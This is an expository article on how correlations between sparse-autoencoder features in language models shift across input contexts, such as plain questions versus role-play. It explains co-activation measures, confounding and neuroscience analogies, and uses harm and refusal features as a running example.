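# How correlations among a neural network's internal features shift across input contexts

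## Features, co-activation and context

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next piece of text from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, can break an activation down into features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a unit read from it, that responds to some property of the input, such as French text, computer code or a request for something dangerous. Some features tend to be active together. Researchers can measure this with a table of correlations, which has one number for every pair of features, and can compute a separate table for each kind of input.

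Whether the correlations between features change with the input is still mostly an open question. The same model may answer a plain question, play a villain, receive a jailbreak (a prompt built to get past its safety training) or process text that looks like a test of its behaviour. Many experiments show individual features becoming more or less active in such situations, but far fewer compare the correlations, so much of the evidence is indirect. Some of the most useful methods come from neuroscience, where researchers face the same problem with correlations between brain regions.

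### From text to directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the two basic components: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process information within each position. Both add their results to the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers usually trace this picture to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If $x_{l-1}$ is the vector at one position after layer $l-1$, the next layer performs two additions:

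$$x' = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_l(x_{l-1},\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_l = x' + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x')$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the word "bomb" differs between a chemistry question and a film review. Below, "context" means the surrounding input that frames a request, such as a role the prompt assigns, the conversation so far, or signs that the model is being tested.

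Most interpretability methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) formulates this as the expectation that a given property has, at least approximately, one unit vector $\hat d$ such that the projection $h(x)^\top \hat d$ of the activation $h(x)$ rises steadily with the presence of the property in the input $x$.

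How far the linear representation hypothesis holds is less settled than its wide use suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle on which some language models represent the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding features that are not directions doesn't show that none are. Lee and colleagues prefer each claim to specify one model, one location inside it, one feature and one dataset. The choice of feature mattered in one of their examples, a small network trained on moves of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones.

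Of the items on that list, the dataset matters most here, because a new context is in effect a new dataset. Evidence that a direction tracks a concept in short, plain questions does not automatically apply to a long role-play.

### Reading features with a sparse autoencoder

A model appears to use many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. It could represent the extra concepts with slightly overlapping directions, but this arrangement, called superposition, is useful only if few of the concepts are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) relied on that sparsity to look for the directions in small models, one of which has a residual stream of only 512 dimensions. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from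 a large dictionary.

In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $f$ is a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, because the function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. Each $d_i$ is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$: the direction that belongs to feature $i$. The coefficient $f_i$ gives the feature's strength on that token, and $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

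$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, and $S(f)$ penalises the use of many features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. For $S$, Cunningham and colleagues used the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (the L1 penalty), while McDougall and colleagues used the number of non-zero coefficients (L0). An L1 penalty also reduces the strength of the features that stay active, and an L0 penalty does not, so the choice matters when correlating strengths. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token.

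An SAE learns features without being given a list of concepts to find. Researchers, or another language model, then label the features from the texts that activate them most, and the labels can mislead. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, that fired mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank". Another feature, labelled as mentions of coffee, hardly depended on context, a difference that the labels did not indicate.

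The SAE loss also scores each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that this amounts to assuming that features are independent across tokens and that every token needs about the same number of them. In the two language models studied, however, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, and the activations spread over more dimensions as a text went on. If the SAE then allows too few active features, it can assign quite different sets of features to activations that are close together. A change in which SAE features fire together could therefore, in principle, come from the SAE rather than the underlying model.

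### Joint activity and its matrix

Two features co-activate when both are active on the same token or within the same stretch of text, and the choice of window can change whether a pair counts as co-activating. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) counted two features as occurring together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, and found that features for code and mathematics formed their own group. Many pairs in such a group may seldom fire on the same token. The signal along a feature's direction also persists after the token that triggered it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that this signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

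Correlation adds strength to the picture. For features $i$ and $j$ in context $c$,

$$C^{(c)}_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_c(f_i, f_j)}{\mathrm{SD}_c(f_i)\,\mathrm{SD}_c(f_j)}$$

where the covariance and the standard deviations run over all tokens, or all stretches of text, from that context. A value of 1 means that the two features rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one falls as the other rises. The values for all pairs form the feature-by-feature correlation matrix. Even a small SAE with 16,000 features has roughly 130 million distinct pairs, most of which are rarely active, and that is one reason why researchers also use other measures of co-activation.

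The correlation between two features' activations is different from the angle between their directions $d_i$ and $d_j$. Two features with perpendicular directions can be active on exactly the same texts, just as a hiker on a path that climbs steadily northward gains latitude and height together, even though north and up are perpendicular. The angle is fixed once the dictionary is trained, whereas the correlation depends on which texts the model processes.

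### A harmful request and a refusal

A model might have a "harmful request" feature, H, that is active when a user asks for something dangerous, and a "refusal" feature, R, that is active when the model is about to decline. This pair is a simplified version of what several groups have found in real models.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified a direction for harmfulness distinct from the one for refusal. They told the two apart by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs. They appended a question to a harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer as "No".

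In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found separate SAE features for harm and refusal in two open chat models, and found that the harm features act on the refusal features. Intervening on the harm features suppressed refusal features at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for randomly chosen features. Lindsey and colleagues used a related kind of dictionary on Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced a similar chain from features for particular dangers, through general "harmful request" features, to refusal.

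The harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Although the directions barely overlap, one would expect both features to be active whenever the model refuses a plainly harmful request.

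Treating each side as a single feature is convenient but inaccurate. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal has several directions, with some SAE features shared across types of refusal and others specific to one. In their LessWrong summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers report that harmfulness shows at the last token of the user's instruction, whereas refusal shows at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction. Counting co-activation token by token might therefore miss the link between H and R entirely, but counting it per request would catch it.

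Now suppose that a researcher collects 100 plain requests and 100 requests set inside a story, and notes for each request whether H and R are active. With invented numbers, two of the possible outcomes are these:

| Requests | H active | R active | Both active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 40 | 34 | 0.75 |
| Story, outcome A | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Story, outcome B | 40 | 40 | 16 | 0 |

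In outcome A, an average shift, each feature is active half as often as in plain requests, but the correlation between the two is unchanged. In outcome B, a correlation shift, each feature is as common as before, but the two are active together on only 16 requests, the number expected by chance (40% of 40%). Joint activity falls from 34 requests to 16 in both outcomes, so counting co-activations alone cannot distinguish them. Comparing averages cannot detect outcome B, because the averages are unchanged. Real data will usually contain both kinds of shift.

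The table also doesn't show whether H still represents the same thing in stories. There, H might respond to menace in the plot, such as a villain's threat, rather than to what the user wants. The correlation could then drop to zero even if harmful requests and refusals remained as closely related as before. It could also stay the same even though H's meaning had changed. The coefficients alone can't reveal whether this has happened, so the stories have to be labelled independently for harmful requests to check whether H still follows the labels. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such changes in meaning for a direction fitted to factual answers.

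### What depends on a stable meaning

Much practical work with features, such as listing the important ones, assumes that H means the same thing everywhere. To find refusal features, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* scores each SAE feature by how much more often it fires on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. Each score covers a single feature on one pair of prompt collections. This method would pick out H and R in plain requests, and it would pick out the same two under outcome B, even though they are no longer related there.

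A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The most basic kind computes a weighted sum of each token's activation values and averages these sums over the text. Probes take little compute to run, and Google uses them in Gemini to detect attempted cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs generalised poorly to long ones. This was partly because of how the probes pooled tokens. Averaging dilutes a few harmful lines in a long document, and using the highest-scoring token instead helped. A probe's failure in a new context is a reason to check whether the underlying direction has changed meaning, but the cause may be something else, such as pooling.

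Steering vectors apply the same assumption to controlling a model's behavior. Yeo and colleagues computed a refusal direction as the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. A vector built this way does not capture which features vary together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that in practice directions can drift across layers or languages and are rarely exactly perpendicular, so steering one feature may disturb others. If those other features co-occur with different features in a story than in a plain request, the side effects may differ too, though a correlation alone cannot establish that.

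None of these changes requires the model to learn in the usual sense. Its weights and the SAE's stay fixed during use, so the coefficient of H at a given position is a fixed function of the tokens up to that position. Any difference in the correlation matrix between two contexts must therefore come from the input, which includes the model's own earlier output. Lindsey and colleagues note that attention patterns, which govern how much each position takes from the ones before it, vary from prompt to prompt, so the same weights can perform different computations.

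## Measuring which features are active together

A co-activation map is a table with a score for every pair of features. Researchers usually then group the features that score highly with one another. The process has six steps: choosing a layer and a dictionary, deciding when a feature counts as active, choosing a unit of time, counting co-activations, scoring each pair, and clustering the features. Several of these choices can change whether two features look related, even when the model's activations are the same.

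### From activations to counts

An SAE reads one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, so a map covers only what is present there. The map also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke found clusters of features that fire together in GPT-2 Small, including one that seems to track position within a web address, but the clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAE grew wider. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* reports that features co-occur more than chance predicts even in large SAEs, though less than in small ones. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, probably explains the decline. Comparing two contexts therefore requires using the same dictionary for both.

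Dictionaries may also be least reliable for the features that co-occur most. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that SAE training on synthetic data recovered the true features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a critical level. *Broken Latents* describes a toy model in which a "parent" feature (such as "animal") is always active when its "child" (such as "dog") is. The SAE's unit for the parent stopped firing when the child was active, so a map built from that SAE would wrongly show the two features as never active together.

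Studies set different thresholds for counting a feature as active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses any value above zero, while Li and colleagues required a coefficient above 1. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, rejected fixed cut-offs because maximum strength varies so much between features that one might never reach a value that another almost always exceeds. They counted a feature as active if it reached at least 20% of its own maximum.

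A threshold can make a change in a feature's average strength look like a change in co-activation. Suppose a story halves the strength of the "harmful request" feature H on every token. With a fixed cut-off of 1, tokens where H's strength was between 1 and 2 no longer count as active, so any co-activation with the refusal feature R on those tokens also drops out of the count. If the cut-off is 20% of the maximum and the researcher recalculates the maximum within the stories, the cut-off halves too, which hides the change.

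The counting itself is simple. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each token and a column for each feature, holding 1 where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$N = X^\top X$$

gives the number of tokens on which each pair is active together, and the diagonal entry $N_{ii}$ gives the number on which feature $i$ is active at all. The difficulty is the amount of text this takes. For one pair of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Small, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of feature pairs fired together on ten tokens or fewer in a sample of 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens the figure was still 86%. They settled on 10 million, because the correlations computed from 100 million differed by only 0.00019 on average. That average is less reassuring than it sounds, since most of the correlations are close to zero in both samples. An experiment with 500 role-play prompts of 200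 tokens each would have 100,000 tokens, a hundredth of what they used.

### Scoring a pair

Raw counts favour features that are common. Suppose that, out of 10,000 tokens, feature A is active on 100, feature B on 200, and both on 50:

| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A inactive | 150 | 9,750 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If A and B were unrelated, one would expect them to coincide on about 2 tokens (1% of 2% of 10,000). The correlation defined in the previous section is known in full as the Pearson correlation. Applied to the strengths $f_i$ and $f_j$, it uses all the information about how hard each feature fires, but it captures only straight-line relations, and for rare features a handful of very strong tokens can dominate the result. Applied to the zeros and ones in $X$, it becomes the phi coefficient:

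$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\bullet}\,n_{0\bullet}\,n_{\bullet 1}\,n_{\bullet 0}}} = \frac{50 \cdot 9750 - 50 \cdot 150}{\sqrt{100 \cdot 9900 \cdot 200 \cdot 9800}} \approx 0.34$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of tokens with both active, $n_{10}$ the number with only A active, and so on, and a dot marks a row or column total. Jaccard similarity divides the tokens on which both are active by the tokens on which at least one is: 50 out of 250, or 0.20. Li and colleagues tried these two and three others, which give very different values for the same pair:

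| Measure | Calculation | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | as above | 0.34 | Strength |
| Jaccard | 50 / 250 | 0.20 | Strength; tokens with neither active |
| Dice | 2 × 50 / (100 + 200) | 0.33 | The same as Jaccard, and ranks pairs identically |
| Overlap | 50 / 100 | 0.50 | Strength; how often the commoner feature fires alone |
| Simple matching | (50 + 9,750) / 10,000 | 0.98 | Strength; whether the features agree in activity or in silence |

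Simple matching is nearly useless for sparse features, since A and B would still score 0.97 if they never fired together. Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, which is higher than that of the clearly related A and B, but a phi of 0. A high Jaccard similarity may also mean that the dictionary contains nearly the same feature twice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity to look for such duplicates in SAEs for image models. In an SAE for the image-and-text model CLIP, about 1,700 features scored above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

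Phi does allow for chance, but its range depends on how common the two features are. With A active on 100 tokens and B on 200, phi cannot exceed 0.70, even if B is active whenever A is. It also can't fall below −0.01, so it barely distinguishes two rare features that are never active together from two that are unrelated. The upper limit matters when comparing contexts. Suppose B is active whenever A is in both plain questions and stories, but B is active on 200 tokens in the questions and 2,000 in the stories. Phi then falls from 0.70 to 0.20. This is technically a change in correlation, but it comes entirely from B's higher average activity in stories.

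Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the joint frequency with the frequency expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)} = \log_2 \frac{0.005}{0.01 \times 0.02} \approx 4.6$$

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) uses pointwise mutual information (PMI) to group features in models of gene expression. PMI can give a high score to a single coincidence. Two features that each fire once in 10,000 tokens, on the same token, get a PMI of 13.3 bits.

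Some researchers also condense a whole table of scores into one number. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured co-occurrence as the mean absolute phi over pairs of features. This average is reasonable for comparing dictionaries, but it could miss a change between contexts in which some pairs become more correlated and others less.

None of these scores shows whether a third feature accounts for the link. Partial correlation, the correlation left between two variables after the linear influence of others is removed, is a way to check. For a single third feature K,

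$$\rho_{AB \cdot K} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AK}\,\rho_{BK}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AK}^2)(1-\rho_{BK}^2)}}$$

Suppose K responds to Python code and is active on 150 of the 10,000 tokens, including 73 of A's tokens and 103 of B's. Its correlation with each is about 0.59. The product of these two correlations is 0.35, nearly the same as the 0.34 correlation between A and B, so the partial correlation between A and B, controlling for K, is about zero. Within Python code, A and B are active together about as often as chance predicts.

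Inverting the correlation matrix makes it possible to control for all other features at once. If $\Theta$ is the inverse, the partial correlation of $i$ and $j$ is $-\Theta_{ij}/\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\Theta_{jj}}$. With more features than samples the inverse doesn't exist, and with thousands of rarely active features it is unstable, so methods for building conditional-dependence graphs usually assume that most links are zero. Partial correlation also misses non-linear relations and can control only for features in the table. If the dictionary has no unit for Python code, A and B will still look directly related. Controlling for a feature can also create a correlation that was not there before, as can happen with A and B when both help to activate K and K is held constant.

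### What "together" means

The example above uses single tokens as the unit, but a longer unit can reverse the result. Two features, C and D, might each be active on 100 of the 10,000 tokens but never on the same one, for example if C responds to opening brackets and D to closing brackets. Their phi across tokens is then −0.01. If the text is divided into 40 blocks of 250 tokens, and both features are active in the same ten blocks, which contain code, and in no others, their phi across blocks is 1.

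Long units can also make unrelated features look related. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens appears in 92% of 256-token blocks. Two independent features of this kind appear together in about 85% of blocks and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.86. Their phi is still 0, so a long unit is much riskier with Jaccard than with phi.

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) measured how the choice of text unit affects which features count as active together. They ran a biology textbook through a model and used SAEs with about 65,000 features to extract features from the model's activations. They first filtered out features that were not specific to biology, such as those for punctuation and formatting, partly by comparing the textbook with others on history and geology. They counted a feature as present in a sentence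 if its strongest activation there exceeded a threshold set for that feature, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence there. They then computed the Jaccard similarity between features at each level and kept the strongest links.

When features were counted together by sentence, 87% of the total link weight joined features that belonged mainly to the same chapter. The share was 81% for paragraphs, 58% for subchapters and 23% for chapters. At chapter level, the distance between two features from the same chapter was 98% of the distance between features from different chapters, so hardly any of the book's structure was left. A feature that is active in one sentence counts as present in the whole chapter, and a textbook has few chapters to count, so it is not surprising that nearly all the features look related to one another. Winnicki and colleagues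 used chapter information to choose the features, which probably raises the scores. That can't explain the decline, though, because the features were the same at every level.

For chat models, it often makes sense to count two features as active together if both fire anywhere in the same request, since the signals for harm and refusal can appear at different tokens. This causes a problem when requests differ in length, because a feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will appear in about 39% of 50-token questions and more than 99% of 500-token role-plays. Comparing blocks of equal length avoids this, although longer prompts then contribute more blocks.

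A fixed block may not suit every feature anyway. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives each feature a running average $m$ that carries over from token to token. For a single feature with strength $f_t$ at token $t$,

$$m_t = (1-\lambda)\, f_t + \lambda\, m_{t-1}$$

where training sets the persistence $\lambda$ for each feature separately. Most features turned out to be short-lived, and a small minority were very persistent. The slowest ones carried information about the subject of the text, and a simple classifier could read the subject from them nearly as well as from features chosen with the help of subject labels. Correlating these running averages instead of the strengths themselves would in effect give each feature a window of its own. The drawback is that two slow features can drift up and down together for a while by accident, so short samples would produce more false links.

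### Feature groups in Gemma

Li and colleagues made the most detailed map of this kind for a language model. They used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and an SAE at layer 12 with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active on each token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text. They took up to 1,024 consecutive tokens from each document and counted co-occurrences within blocks of 256 tokens, so each document supplied at most four blocks.

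Li and colleagues then grouped the features by spectral clustering. This method connects features with links of different strengths and divides them into a chosen number of groups, cutting weak links where it can. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary debates, and one for long scientific papers. The code-and-mathematics group appeared whichever of the five co-occurrence measures was used.

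The researchers wanted to know whether features that fire together also have similar directions in activation space. They tested this in two ways:

- They clustered the features a second time, by the cosine similarity of their directions, and measured how much the two sets of groups had in common. The score they used, adjusted mutual information, corrects for chance agreement. The overlap was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the direction-based groups.
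- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction alone and tested it on the 20% of features held back from training. It did better than a classifier given random directions, by 74 standard deviations.

Phi gave the best match with the directions in both tests. This is a reason to prefer it if one expects direction and co-activation to be related, but it is not evidence that phi is the best measure of co-activation in general. The standard deviations measure how unlikely the match is to be a coincidence, not how close it is. With 16,000 features, even a loose relation would be many standard deviations from chance.

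Neither test shows whether the groups would be the same in a different context. Li and colleagues computed one table for all their text together, so the groups may largely reflect the types of document in the collection. Two features that respond to programming languages but are unrelated within any given program will still co-occur in a mixed collection, because both are inactive in parliamentary debates. Li and colleagues labelled the groups by document type. They ran 10,000 documents through the model, noted which group had the largest share of its features active in each block, and tallied the results for each part of The Pile. The tallies show that, on average, code activates one set of features and chat another. Testing whether the features inside the code group are related to one another in the same way in code, in chat and in scientific papers would require a separate table for each.

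### Maps across layers

Features at different layers can also be active together. Balcells and colleagues used an SAE with 24,576 features for each of the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small. They compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, which made more than 6 billion pairs. They counted by token, so a link between two features means both were active at the same position in the text.

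Besides Pearson correlation and Jaccard similarity, they used two directional measures. Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier one fires when the later one does. In the worked example, if A is the earlier feature, its sufficiency for B is 0.50 and its necessity is 0.25. When two earlier features both have necessity very close to 1 for a later feature, this suggests that the later one acts as a logical AND of the two. For example, a layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features both fired, one for Baltic places and another for place names, with an emphasis on Estonia.

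Balcells and colleagues treated a feature as a copy of one in the previous layer if the two had a correlation of at least 0.95. A chain of features for words about panic ran through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between successive layers. More than half of all features had no such copy, and in later layers the share rose to 80%. The researchers also grouped features with the Leiden algorithm, which finds sets of points with unusually dense links, and found that some features became more specialised. For example, a feature for "evidence" in law, economics and science was linked to a later one for evidence in court. When they removed the earlier feature of a pair, the later one tended to change more if the two were strongly correlated, but this relation was weak, and weakest when they used Jaccard similarity as the measure.

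A cheaper way to link layers would be to compare the features' directions and skip the activation data altogether. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, found that this misses most of the strong links. They looked for triples in which a feature $s$ already in the residual stream and a feature $u$ in the output of an MLP layer together predict a feature $t$ in the resulting residual stream. If $z$ is the strength of $t$, the score is

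$$\frac{E[z \mid s,u] - E[z \mid s] - E[z \mid u] + E[z]}{\mathrm{SD}(z)}$$

This quantity is large when $s$ and $u$ together predict more than the two do separately, which a table of pairs cannot show. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, removing $u$ changed $t$ by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 triples. In 88% of these, neither $s$ nor $u$ had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with $t$. The figure was 54% for the larger Gemma-3-4B, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples there. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that directions match co-activation for large groups of features within one layer, because individual links between layers are a much more demanding case.

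The largest recent map uses the model's own neurons instead of SAE features. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran 10 million prompts through Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they picked the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted next token, estimating influence by multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the prediction. The map links two neurons if they often matter for the same prediction, which is a stricter condition than being active together.

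Shilov and colleagues scored each pair with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the joint count exceeds the count expected from the neurons' individual frequencies. By the usual formula, A and B in the worked example would have a z-score of about 34. With a hundred times as much text in the same proportions, it would rise to about 345, although phi would still be 0.34. A map of z-scores from a small set of jailbreak prompts would therefore show fewer strong links than one from a large set of ordinary prompts, even if the correlations were equally strong in both. The Leiden algorithm found thousands of groups, some of which also passed ablation tests. One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an".

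Each of these maps has one set of links for the whole body of text. Winnicki and colleagues come closest to comparing contexts. They coloured their map of the biology textbook by how active each feature was in a given chapter, and the chapters on inheritance and on the respiratory system had different regions of high activity. These colours again show only shifts in average activity. The links come from the book as a whole, so if two features were closely related in one chapter and unrelated in the next, both pictures would show the same link between them.

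## How a correlation can change while the weights stay fixed

Suppose a researcher computes one co-activation table for plain questions and another for role-play, using the same model and SAE with the same weights, and the two tables differ. The cause may be the mix of texts in each context, how often the features fire, another feature that drives both members of a pair, or a change in how one feature responds to another. Errors in the SAE can also produce a difference where the model has none.

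### Mixing different kinds of text

Take two features, A and B, that are unrelated within code and also unrelated within prose. Each is active on 40% of tokens in code but on only 2% of tokens in prose. With 5,000 tokens of each, the counts are:

| Text | Tokens | A active | B active | Both active | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Prose | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
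| Combined | 10,000 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 802 | 0.22 |

In the combined sample, we would expect A and B to be active on the same token 441 times if they were independent, but this happens 802 times. When A is active, the text is probably code, where B is much more common.

The law of total covariance covers the general case. If $Z$ is the kind of text, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = E[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Cov}(E[A \mid Z],\ E[B \mid Z])$$

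The first term is the average covariance inside each kind of text, which is zero here. The second is the covariance between the averages, which equals $p(1-p)(0.40-0.02)^2$ when a share $p$ of the tokens is code, or 0.0361 for an even mix. Dividing 0.0361 by the variance of each feature, 0.21 × 0.79, gives the phi of 0.22.

Phi also depends on $p$. It is 0.24 when 10% of the tokens are code and 0.06 when 90% are. Two contexts can therefore have quite different correlations between A and B just because one contains more code, even if A and B are uncorrelated within code and within prose.

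Mixing different kinds of text can even reverse the sign of a correlation, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose A is active on 40% of code tokens and 2% of prose tokens, B is active on 2% of code tokens and 40% of prose tokens, and in each kind of text the rarer feature fires only when the more common one does. Phi is then 0.17 within code and 0.17 within prose, but −0.15 in an even mix of the two.

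### Signal and noise

Neuroscientists divide correlations in much the same way. They usually present each stimulus many times, because a neuron's response varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus is the same. The signal correlation of two neurons is the correlation between their average responses across different stimuli. The noise correlation is the correlation between their trial-to-trial departures from those averages. With $a_{st}$ and $b_{st}$ for the two responses to stimulus $s$ on trial $t$, and a bar for the average over trials,

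$$r_{\mathrm{signal}} = \mathrm{corr}(\bar a_s,\ \bar b_s), \qquad r_{\mathrm{noise}} = \mathrm{corr}(a_{st} - \bar a_s,\ b_{st} - \bar b_s)$$

*Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* applies these definitions to responses to 72 moving patterns of stripes. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* describes the raw correlation between two neurons as made up of signal and noise correlations. The signal and noise covariances add up to the raw covariance, by the law of total covariance with the stimulus as $Z$, but the correlations do not add up because each has its own denominator. If we treat code and prose as two stimuli in the example above, A and B have a signal correlation of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.

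A language model has no trial-to-trial noise. If it processes the same tokens twice, it computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so a noise correlation for a single fixed text would be zero divided by zero. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* distinguishes internal noise, which remains when everything about the stimulus is fixed, from external noise, which comes from nuisance variables (properties of the stimulus other than the one under study). A language model has only external noise. A hundred stories that each contain a harmful request will differ in plot, length, wording and topic, and this variation among inputs within a context takes the place of trial-to-trial noise.

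The within-context correlation $C^{(c)}$ is thus the counterpart of a noise correlation. For role-play, it measures whether the role-plays with more A also tend to have more B, and a correlation shift is a change in this tendency. If role-play raises the average activity of both A and B, that is a signal effect, not a correlation shift.

The line between signal and noise depends on how narrowly the researcher defines a context. Once the researcher labels the stories by genre, some of the variation that counted as noise becomes signal, and the correlation within each genre may differ from the correlation across all stories. Brain researchers can narrow the context to a single stimulus and still measure noise across repeated trials. For a language model, the nearest thing to a repeated trial is to sample several replies to the same prompt. The randomness is in the choice of each token, and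 the activations are still a fixed function of the text so far.

### How often the features fire

The previous section gave examples in which the activity rates of two features limited their phi. The limit is easy to derive. Two features can't be active together more often than the rarer one is active at all. If the rarer is active on a share $p$ of tokens and the commoner on a share $q$, the covariance is at most $p - pq$, and so

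$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{p - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

If one feature fires on 1% of tokens and another on 10%, their phi coefficient can be at most 0.30, and it is −0.03 if they never fire on the same token. So if A and B always fire together on 1% of tokens in plain questions, their phi is 1 there, but it falls to at most 0.30 in a story where B fires on 10% of tokens and A still fires on 1%.

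*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) notes that phi can reach both −1 and 1 only when each event has a probability of one half, and concludes that it is "not a particularly useful measure of dependence". That seems too harsh for comparing pairs of features that activate at similar rates, but the criticism is fair for comparing contexts, because those rates readily change from one context to another.

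Dividing phi by its cap does not solve the problem, because phi depends on how often the units are active even when the cap is 1. An SAE unit computes a score and becomes active only if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores of two units follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 in every context, and a change of context only moves both scores up or down. Phi is then 0.12 when each unit is active on 1% of tokens, 0.25 at 10%, and 0.33 at 50%. The cap is 1 in all three cases because the two units are active equally often. Real scores may not follow bell curves, in which case these numbers would differ.

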